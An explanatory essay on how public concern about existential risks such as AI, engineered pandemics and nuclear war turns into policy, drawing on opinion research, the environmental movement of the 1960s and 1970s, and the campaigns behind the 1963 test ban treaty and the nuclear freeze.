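The best argument for talking first about near-term harms is that governments rarely act against a powerful industry unless many voters care. Trippenbach and colleagues use the example of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Outrage over these deaths could lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Once regulators have such powers, they can use them against dangers that few voters think about. Environmental policy grew in a similar way, as separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy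 were combined into one agenda.

They admit that the process could stop early. A government might require age checks and parental controls, the public might lose interest, and nobody would have any new power to inspect the most capable systems.

One reason to talk about extinction directly is that measures against near harms may do little to prevent it. A test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm does not show whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and retraining schemes for displaced workers do even less to address that danger. This is a problem for the near-harms strategy because jobs were the strongest theme in the survey. Trippenbach and colleagues use the suicides to show how acting on a near harm could bring wider benefits, but they give no similar example for jobs. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about employment also risk looking dishonest when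 people discover their real motive.

The same choice arises with pandemics. Preparing for influenza includes funding laboratories and disease surveillance that would also help against an engineered virus. But Bostrom warns that extra research money could go to lesser risks that scientists already know how to study, or to global catastrophes that are unlikely to cause extinction.

Some critics think campaigners should not talk about extinction at all. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that did not rule out catastrophe but called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The same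 article adds an objection on behalf of the global South, that rich countries' fears about the future attract investment while people elsewhere are already suffering harm.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

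The extinction stories raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The result did not appear in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

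Participants in the experiments read only five headlines, and the experiments measured only individuals' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the distraction might instead affect what institutions fund or what regulators notice. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses this wider question and finds the charge of distraction largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown while people debated extinction.

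Taken together, the studies favour leading with harms people recognise while being open about extinction, since mentioning it seems to do little damage to campaigns about near-term harms. The wording of the law a campaign asks for matters more. A law that voters support to protect their children is also useful against extinction if it lets a regulator test any powerful AI system for any serious danger, but not if it covers only children's chatbots.

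### The hazards of public alarm

Fear can make people give up. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises a standard theory of fear appeals by the communication researcher Kim Witte, in which people judge both how serious a threat is and whether they can do anything about it. People who feel threatened tend to protect themselves if they feel able to act, but may deny the danger or avoid thinking about it if they feel helpless. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen reviewed many studies and found that strong fear appeals with a clear solution change behaviour more than weak ones.

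Extinction is a hard case for this theory because nobody can disarm a nuclear state alone, the way a smoker can quit smoking. The Americans in Coleman and colleagues' study thought ordinary citizens were the least able to reduce the risk. The remedy is to pair each warning with a step that people can demand. In 2020, Ord gave the example of renewing New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons that was due to expire the following year. He also thinks humanity could raise its chance of getting through the century to 99%.

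People whose warnings don't come true can lose credibility. One person who rejected the 2023 statement remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Carl Sagan warned that nuclear winter might cause extinction, but Ord says researchers now working on the subject do not consider that likely.

The problem would remain even if every warning were well judged. If Ord's estimate of one in six per century is right and the risk is spread evenly, any given decade has a 98% chance of passing without an existential catastrophe. People who judge a warning by whether the disaster has happened will nearly always conclude that it was a false alarm. Those who give warnings can protect themselves somewhat by stating probabilities, making nearer predictions that others can check, and admitting when those predictions are wrong. They could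 predict, for example, what a technology will be able to do by a certain year. This won't satisfy everyone, since in a headline a one-in-six chance sounds much like a prediction of doom.

A danger can also become associated with one political party. The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues hints at this, since messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters, while the researchers describe children's safety as a concern of both parties. More reassuringly, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey answers, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing rules went far enough, and did not simply follow partisan cues. But attitudes seemed more tied to ideology and emotion among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. Campaigns that persuade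 more people of the danger could therefore make the issue more partisan. Having spokespeople from several parties present the same specific proposal might help, though this study did not test that.

Publicity can point people who want to do harm towards dangerous methods. Ord notes that students in science competitions were repeating major advances in genetic engineering within two years of their discovery. As more people gain such abilities, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to kill on a vast scale, as members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. A detailed account of how an engineered pandemic might start, meant to alarm voters, could also inform that person.

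Campaigners can usually leave such details out, because people can support inspections or a larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention without knowing them. But secrecy makes trust harder to earn, because the public cannot check a warning when the evidence for it is secret. Bostrom thinks that humanity may need to restrict some hazardous information, but he adds that a system able to censor it worldwide and indefinitely could lead to a repressive regime, and so to another kind of existential catastrophe.

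He also worries about what governments might do with public fear. He writes that "speculative risk-mongering" could serve to justify self-interested aggression, costly and oppressive security agencies, or limits on civil liberties. A government might attack a rival's laboratory because of a threat that nobody outside its intelligence services could verify. Such actions could increase existential risk overall. Ord similarly told Fitch that institutions which believe they must never fail even once may overreach without noticing.

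Bostrom suggests getting round this by keeping the total amount of fear roughly constant. As people worry more about existential risk, they should worry less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand. He imagines a fixed supply of "fear tokens" to divide among the risks. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that people don't naturally do this, because concern about catastrophe rose without a consistent fall in concern about anything else. This result is evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract the public from other problems, but it also implies that such talk adds to the total amount of alarm.

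A more practical safeguard is to ask whether a proposed measure also binds the government proposing it. Mutual inspections under a treaty would open that government's laboratories to foreign inspectors, so it would have little reason to invent a threat to justify them. An air strike or a secret surveillance programme places no such burden on the government proposing it, so the public should demand much stronger evidence before accepting either.

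## How does public concern become policy?

A worry that most people share can still fail to become an enforced law. People first have to be concerned about a danger, and then give it weight against other issues, for instance when they vote, which is called salience. The issue has to reach the agenda, the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Somebody has to draft a proposal, a government has to adopt and fund it, and officials have to enforce it.

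If an issue had a 70% chance of getting from each of these seven steps to the next, it would have only a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of getting from concern to enforcement. The real steps depend on one another and don't always come in this order, since experts often draft proposals years before anyone else is interested. But the arithmetic helps explain how a danger can worry most of the public for decades and lead to very little policy.

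### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. In the fourth, some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and some get bored. By then, another issue has usually begun to alarm the public. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it did before the cycle began.

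Downs thought this was most likely to happen to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting. Existential risk fits this description well. Outside a crisis it hurts nobody yet, some of the technologies behind it bring profit or military power, and there is nothing for television to show in a decade when no engineered virus escapes.

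Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the article, points to Gallup's regular question about the country's most important problem. People name the economy year after year, while most other issues come and go.

The cycle matters less if it produces lasting institutions. Downs observed that agencies and programmes set up while attention is high almost always persist after it fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested his theory on American federal organisations, found that reorganisation peaked when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. Anyone who wants a new institution therefore has a limited time to set it up.

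### Proposals have to be ready

The political scientist John Kingdon explained what has to happen in that time in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Drawing on 247 interviews with American officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport, he found three largely independent processes, or "streams". Problems gain and lose attention, specialists develop and argue over proposals, and the political situation changes with elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which all three come together, often because someone who has promoted a proposal for years attaches it to the new problem.

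An issue can fail at this stage even when it has everyone's attention. Kingdon found that proposals survive among specialists only if they look workable, fit the values of the people who must approve them, and seem affordable. The Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of American immigration, where both parties recognise a problem but neither is likely to support the other's proposals.

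The American drug law of 1962 is an example of a policy window. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his opponents had removed most of the substance from his bill. Then newspapers reported that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and that one reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. Congress passed a strengthened bill within three months. It required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The law left out Kefauver's measures against high drug prices, which had been his original purpose.

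A policy window tends to favour whatever proposal is ready, even if it doesn't closely match the disaster. People with a well-drafted plan against engineered pandemics might get it through after an ordinary outbreak, but an agency could use the same opportunity to push through a surveillance plan it had already written.

### Does public opinion move policy?

In the United States, where most of the research comes from, policy changes tend to match shifts in public opinion, though political scientists dispute how much opinion causes them. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in Americans' policy preferences between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. Of 357 significant shifts in opinion, policy moved the same way in 153 cases, the opposite way in 78, and not at all in 120, with a handful unclear. When policy moved, it matched the shift in opinion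 about two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. The match was closest for large, stable shifts on salient issues. Page and Shapiro also found signs that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against concluding that American democracy is responsive throughout.

Governments are much more likely to follow public opinion when the public favours the status quo than when it wants change, and nearly every measure against existential risk would be a change. The political scientist Alan Monroe studied American policy decisions between 1980 and 1993. Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social change, reports that the government kept the status quo in 70% of the cases where the public favoured it. Monroe found that the public got the changes it wanted only about 45% of the time.

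Even these figures may be too high, because pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the American policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and finds little or no relationship between public opinion and policy outcomes.

Benjamin Page later became more pessimistic about the public's influence on policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), he and Martin Gilens examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among middle-income people and affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile), recorded the positions of powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. Middle-income support seemed to matter when considered alone, but its estimated effect fell to 0.03 in a statistical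 model that included all three, compared with 0.76 for affluent support and 0.56 for interest groups' positions (zero means no effect). The government adopted about 18% of changes that only a fifth of affluent people favoured, and 45% of those that four fifths favoured.

Newspapers took this to mean that America was an oligarchy, but other political scientists objected. The two income groups had such similar preferences that a model could hardly separate their effects. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185. The affluent got their way on 53% of those 185, and the middle-income group on 47%. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page replied that ordinary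 people have no influence of their own if they win because the rich happen to agree with them.

The dispute over how income affects political influence probably matters less for existential risk than two findings that survived it. Organised groups have real influence, and even policies with strong support among the affluent failed more often than not. There is no evidence that rich and middle-income people disagree much about avoiding extinction, but the owners of an industry that a safety law would restrict certainly want something different from both.

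### Why salience counts for more than agreement

Suppose that 80 of every 100 voters favour a law restricting some dangerous technology and 20 oppose it. Most supporters care more about other issues, and only 2 of the 80 would change their vote over this one. The opponents include people who work in the industry, and 10 of the 20 would change theirs. A legislator who sides with the majority loses eight votes on balance. Now suppose that an accident makes the issue more important to voters, so that 20 of the supporters would vote on it. The same legislator now gains ten votes, even though nobody has changed sides. Winning over the opponents would be much harder than getting another tenth of the supporters to care.

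Salience also affects how well politicians know public opinion. In several countries, politicians have been no better than ordinary citizens at guessing what the public thinks, but they guess more accurately when an issue is salient. When an issue gets little attention, a minister may oppose a popular measure because they sincerely believe voters would dislike it.

Citizens make similar mistakes about one another. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those surveyed, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average they guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. People underestimated their compatriots in every country. A larger share, 89%, wanted their government to do more.

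Respondents could say yes to a hypothetical contribution without paying anything, so the share who would actually pay is presumably below 69%. People's underestimate of others' willingness to contribute still matters, because those who thought others would contribute were more likely to say they would too. In an earlier experiment with 8,000 Americans, the same team found that telling people how many others acted on climate change, or thought people should, made them more willing to donate and to support climate policies.

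Nobody has asked the same question about extinction in 125 countries. People may well keep quiet about extinction for fear of sounding like cranks. If so, publishing good polls would be one of the cheapest ways to raise the issue's salience. But this only works if hidden support exists. Americans ranked extinction low compared with other issues, and publicising that result would not help a campaign.

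### How a rule spreads between states

Measures against existential risk usually need many countries to adopt them, so a campaign that succeeds in one parliament has to be repeated elsewhere. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms, or shared standards of acceptable conduct, spread among states. First, committed individuals and organisations persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments join, the process reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which others adopt the norm largely to be seen as respectable members of the international community. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

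The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have joined, or some 65 countries today. Finnemore and Sikkink's best example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

They add that some states are "critical" because the norm fails in its purpose without them. A norm against an existential danger would usually stall at winning over these states. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it still saved many lives because mines laid elsewhere were killing people. A ban on a weapon that could end humanity would achieve much less if the few states able to build it stayed out. A norm can also lose support after reaching the final stage. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving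 the landmine treaty.

### From *Silent Spring* to environment ministries

Toby Ord uses environmental policy as his example, and it passed through every step. The United States created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, but Macmillan's *Green and Global*, a history textbook, describes such early efforts to protect nature as the work of writers, scientists and some officials, without a mass following. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* came out in September 1962.

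| Step | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| Concern | Carson's book describes the damage done by DDT and other pesticides. She testifies to the Senate in June 1963. |
| Salience | The share of Americans naming air and water pollution among the top three problems for government rises from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. |
| Agenda | An oil spill off California and a burning river in Ohio make news in 1969. About 20 million people join the first Earth Day in April 1970. |
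| Proposal | Senate staff draft a strict clean air bill, and a presidential advisory council recommends a single environmental agency. |
| Adoption | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opens in December 1970, and Congress passes the Clean Air Act the same month. |
| Funding | The EPA takes over the staff and budgets of existing programmes. |
| Enforcement | The EPA bans nearly all uses of DDT in June 1972. |

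The US banned DDT almost ten years after Carson's *Silent Spring* was published. According to The Conversation, Carson asked the Senate in 1963 to curb pesticide sales and aerial spraying, so a proposal of sorts existed early on. But until the end of the decade, the issue lacked salience, and there was no agency to regulate pesticides whose main business wasn't helping farmers. By 1972 American use of DDT had already fallen by about 85% from its 1959 peak, partly because insects had become resistant, so the ban met less opposition than it would have in 1962.

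Carson's book was also one cause among several, along with growing prosperity, visible smog and the habits of protest learned in the civil rights and anti-war movements. But the book gave people a way to interpret later events. When an industrial spill contaminated land at Smarden in southern England, a local man told the press that the subject of *Silent Spring* "had become a reality" there. According to Dialogue Earth, the newspapers then treated a local accident as evidence of a much wider danger.

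Public attention to the environment later followed Downs's pattern, though slowly. The conservative blog Power Line notes that Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in the 1990s that the excitement after the first Earth Day had lasted almost a decade, and that she had seen two full cycles. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of ten years of polling, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had held up.

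That lasting agreement helped the EPA when it came under attack in the early 1980s. Its head, Anne Gorsuch, cut the budget by about a fifth and relaxed enforcement. Congress investigated, the press took an interest, and she resigned in 1983. People whose support had been dormant had an existing agency to defend, with its own staff, legal duties and allies in Congress. Many laws lack that kind of backing and fail at this stage, because the firms they restrict keep attending hearings and lobbying over budgets long after the public has moved on.

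The dates for the six English-speaking countries that Ord most plausibly had in mind support the speed he described to the Future of Life Institute, but they don't quite support his claim that all but one had a cabinet-level post within ten years of the book.

| Country | First national environment post or agency | Within ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Secretary of State for the Environment, 1970 | Yes |
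| United States | EPA, 1970 | Yes, but its head was not in the cabinet |
| Canada | Minister of the Environment, 1971 | Yes |
| Australia | Minister for the Environment, Aborigines and the Arts, 1971 | Yes, but a junior post |
| New Zealand | Minister for the Environment, 1972 | Yes |
| Ireland | Minister for the Environment, 1977 | No |

All of the six except Ireland had a national environment post or agency in time, but only three clearly had one at cabinet level. The claim is false if "English-speaking" includes countries such as India, which did not set up a department of the environment until 1980.

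A ministry's name can also make it sound more significant than it is. Britain's new department consisted mostly of the old ministries for housing, local government, public works and transport, and Ireland created its own largely by renaming the Department of Local Government. The American laws had more effect than any of these names. The Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about five years, and although Congress later postponed the deadlines, the manufacturers eventually made the cuts.

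### What disasters can and can't do

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that draws attention to a wider problem. The Second World War was the largest of the last century, and the institutions that followed came quickly because governments had prepared them during the war. Churchill and Roosevelt set out shared aims in August 1941. Delegates designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at Bretton Woods in July 1944, and the great powers outlined the United Nations that autumn. Fifty countries signed the UN Charter in June 1945, and the US Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2.

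The First World War had created a similar opportunity, but the US Senate refused to let the country join the League of Nations, largely because President Wilson would not compromise with his critics there. Preparation had limits even in 1945. The delegates signed the UN Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, so it makes no provision for nuclear weapons.

COVID-19 should have been an ideal window for measures against pandemics, since many warnings and plans already existed. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, estimated that adequate preparedness would cost one or two dollars per person per year. Governments were spending too little, and earlier alarm had faded. The main American grant for state and local health emergency preparedness had fallen from about $940 million in 2002, just after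 anthrax letters killed five people, to about $675 million in 2020, without adjusting for inflation.

The pandemic produced enormous spending on the emergency itself, but much less on preventing the next one. In 2021 an expert panel for the G20 group of large economies proposed an international fund of $10 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund that opened in 2022 raised about $2 billion in its first two years, a tenth of that rate. The American government spent some $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, about 2% of the relief bill, and Congress did not provide it. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness at the end of that year, but by the summer of 2025 the office had almost no staff. (States also negotiated a new WHO Pandemic Agreement.)

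How people vote helps explain the difference. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level disaster spending with American presidential election results. Voters rewarded the governing party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, whose beneficiaries are harder to identify. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage.

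COVID-19 is evidence against simply waiting for a warning to prompt action. Millions of people died and proposals existed, but the funding still didn't come. Attention went to reopening schools and businesses, the public was exhausted, and public health became a partisan issue in the United States. Perhaps there was an opportunity to act but it was too short, because officials could not work on the next pandemic while they were still fighting this one.

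Governments also tend to fund protection against the kind of disaster that has just happened. After the anthrax letters, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield, which mainly bought drugs and vaccines against known threats such as anthrax and smallpox. These are of limited use against a newly engineered virus. Policy prompted by an existential catastrophe would come too late, so governments would have to act on smaller disasters, near misses or forecasts.

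### Mass campaigns or quiet work?

People who want governments to act on existential risk can try to mobilise the public, or they can work directly with officials. Ord has mostly done the latter. Wiblin lists the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the US National Intelligence Council and the British Prime Minister's Office among the bodies Ord has advised. In 2020 Ord urged people who understand technology to take jobs in government, and warned that the few people concerned about the long-term future would probably alienate those they needed to persuade if they argued against technological progress.

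Quiet work suits cheap measures without powerful opponents. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 inside the annual defence bill, required the government to assess threats including nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence. Hardly any voters heard of it. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published the resulting assessment in 2024. The Act shows how far a few senators and advisers can get without a movement, but it gave nobody the power to shut a laboratory or inspect a company. (International action on the ozone layer and on asteroids also began with specialists.)

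When the public pays little attention to a costly measure, groups that are already organised have the advantage. In 1970, American carmakers had far more lobbyists than environmental groups did, but after millions of people took to the streets that year, the Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to none. Lobbying without public pressure could hardly have produced that vote. A campaign can also win public support and still not achieve its goal, as supporters of a nuclear weapons freeze found in the 1980s.

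Specialist policy work and public campaigns are useful at different times, so they conflict less than their advocates sometimes suggest. Between crises, specialists can draft laws, find sponsors and learn which objections officials will raise. When public attention rises, a campaign can push for the drafted laws. The environmental groups that lasted did both, and hired lawyers and scientists after public attention faded. A small movement with little money should probably draft first, because a campaign without a proposal may use its only chance to win a declaration instead of a law.

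Advisers risk losing access if their allies denounce the officials they advise. Keeping advisers and critics in separate organisations can reduce this risk, though officials may not care much about the distinction.

### One danger at a time, or all of them together?

The environmental precedent only partly supports treating existential risk as one cause. The EPA brought together work on air, water, pesticides and radiation from several departments, but Congress kept passing separate laws for each. A law against existential risk in general would be almost impossible to enforce, because inspectors need to know what counts as a violation, and a rule for a virus laboratory would make no sense for a missile base.

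Campaigns against different dangers also face different opponents. A single campaign against all the dangers would face the biotechnology industry, the armed forces, energy companies and AI developers at once, and a supporter who cared about nuclear weapons might leave over the campaign's position on nuclear power.

A shared organisation that covers several risks has more opportunities to turn public concern into policy than a group that covers only one. Suppose public attention to each of five dangers is high in one year out of ten, independently of the others. A group working on a single danger waits ten years on average for a year of high attention. The chance that at least one of the five has the public's attention in a given year is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), so an office covering all of them would get an opportunity roughly every two and a half years. It could have a separate proposal ready for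 each danger. In practice, attention to one danger can reduce attention to another, as when a war pushes pandemics off the agenda, but a permanent office that keeps drafts for several risks still seems better than either one enormous law or a new campaign after every scare.

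## Did the movement against nuclear weapons change what governments did?

The movement against nuclear weapons is the largest mass movement so far against a danger to all of humanity. It peaked around 1960 and again in the early 1980s, and a major treaty followed each peak. The movement probably deserves much of the credit for the first treaty, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the open air, and less for the second, which abolished a class of missiles. It didn't stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads, and the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

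### Fallout and children's teeth

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Marshall Islands. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Around 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Diplomats had handled the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but fallout could reach ordinary people through the milk they drank.

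Scientists considered the danger to all humanity before the public did. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory speculated in 1945 that exploding 10,000 megatons in the open air might be enough to threaten human life on Earth. Parents worried about a more immediate danger, strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. It fell with rain onto pasture, passed into cows' milk, and lodged in children's bones and teeth because the body absorbs it like calcium.

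The US Atomic Energy Commission was already secretly measuring strontium-90 in human tissue. Its researchers collected more than 1,500 samples, many from dead children whose parents had not consented. In December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began a public survey of strontium-90 in baby teeth, which they asked parents to donate. They eventually collected about 320,000 teeth.

| Results published | Children compared | Rise in strontium-90 |
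|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Born in late 1951 and late 1954 | About threefold |
| 1963 | Born in 1951 and 1957 | Sevenfold |
| 1969 | Born in 1950 and 1963 | 20- to 80-fold |

Popular accounts often get the order of events wrong. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports a fiftyfold rise in strontium-90 between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, and adds that President Kennedy and the Senate saw these findings before the test ban treaty of 1963. They can't have seen the fiftyfold figure, because children lose their first teeth at about six, and those born in 1963 wouldn't have reached that age until about 1969. The figures available to Kennedy showed a much smaller rise, though a threefold increase in three years was still alarming.

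### What moved Kennedy

By then several groups and public figures were campaigning against nuclear testing. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, formed in 1957. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 11,000 scientists. Women Strike for Peace brought tens of thousands of women onto the streets in November 1961. In a 1957 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans said their country should stop testing if every other country did.

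Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement, quotes President Eisenhower privately telling advisers that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". In 1958 Eisenhower suspended tests alongside the Soviet Union and Britain. The suspension lasted until September 1961, when the Soviets resumed testing and Kennedy followed.

The three governments agreed on a treaty in July 1963. In a televised address that month, Kennedy said it could ease tension, reduce fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and limit the arms race in a way that made America safer. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* quotes him on fallout, speaking of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". He did not mention the tooth survey, although his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had discussed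 its results with him.

Wiesner later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, also credited worldwide concern about fallout. Their accounts are valuable because officials have little reason to exaggerate protesters' influence on them. But Kennedy was already seeking a ban, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both him and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a strong reason to reduce tension. Kennedy also feared that China and many other countries would soon have the bomb.

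Public concern mattered again when the treaty reached the Senate. The biologist Barry Commoner, an organiser of the tooth survey, recalled that parents flooded senators with letters. He thought the letters impressed the senators because the parents could spell strontium-90 and explain exactly why it was dangerous. The pollster Louis Harris found that strong support for the treaty rose from 52% in July to 81% in September, when the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

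The government also influenced the movement. The White House encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for ratification, with help from SANE's co-founder Norman Cousins, who had earlier carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Some of the pressure on the Senate therefore came from the government.

### What the treaty left out

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they release little fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. American underground tests continued until 1992 (Mangano 2011, *Incisors in the heartland*). France and China didn't sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

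The treaty's exception for underground tests fits what the public feared, which suggests that public pressure shaped the treaty. But the exception may also exist because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered three. Kennedy also needed the support of his military chiefs, and promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests.

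The treaty worked as a public health measure. PeaceVoice reports that strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years. The number of lives this saved is very uncertain, because estimates of deaths from fallout differ widely. The US Centers for Disease Control estimated about 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans, while the economist Keith Meyers estimated 395,000 to 695,000 excess deaths from the Nevada tests.

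It did much less as arms control. The table shows the superpowers' military stockpiles in round numbers. The earlier rows use historical estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, and the last row uses expert estimates from Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1982 | 23,000 | 33,000 |
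| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Yet the share of Americans who called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to only 16% by 1964, according to the historian Paul Boyer. The test ban illustrates the risk of campaigning on near-term harms. Fear for children's health won a treaty that protected it, but many supporters then stopped campaigning even though the danger of nuclear war remained.

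### The freeze

The second wave began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Both sides would stop together, and each would verify that the other had done so. Forsberg argued that neither would lose by stopping because their arsenals were roughly equal.

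Ronald Reagan's government unintentionally helped the campaign. It planned a large build-up, and some officials talked as though a nuclear war might be survivable. One of them, T. K. Jones, told the journalist Robert Scheer that Americans with enough shovels could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballots in three state senate districts in Massachusetts | Voters approve the freeze |
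| June 1982 | March to Central Park, New York | Up to a million people |
| August 1982 | First vote in the House of Representatives | Freeze loses, 204 to 202 |
| Autumn 1982 | Referendums in ten states | Nine approve, with about 60% of all votes |
| May 1983 | Second House vote | Freeze passes, 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate vote | Freeze loses, 58 to 40 |

Hundreds of city councils and New England town meetings also backed the freeze, and polls usually put support above 70%. But the resolution that passed the House was not binding, and its opponents had weakened it with amendments. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a new missile carrying ten warheads. Walter Mondale supported the freeze in the 1984 presidential election and lost 49 states to Reagan.

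Support for a nuclear freeze was broad, but it fell well below half when pollsters suggested that the Soviets might cheat. Evidently few people based their vote on the issue. Someone could favour a freeze and still choose Reagan because of the economy, or because they trusted him to bargain with Moscow.

Even so, Congress became more reluctant to pay for new weapons. President Carter had planned 200 MX missiles. Reagan cut that to 100, and Congress capped the number at 50 in 1985. The campaign was one cause, along with the cost and the failure to find a convincing place to put the missiles.

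### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In October 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists announced that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the Earth. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war lowered temperatures in continental interiors to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons used against cities might have severe effects. The finding meant that an attack could destroy the attacker's own country even if no one retaliated.

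The scientists wanted to reach the public quickly. Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and the organisers of a conference in Washington hired a public relations firm. The paper appeared in *Science* nearly two months later. Its model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling. Later models have again found severe and long-lasting effects, but by then critics had used the early exaggeration to dismiss the whole subject.

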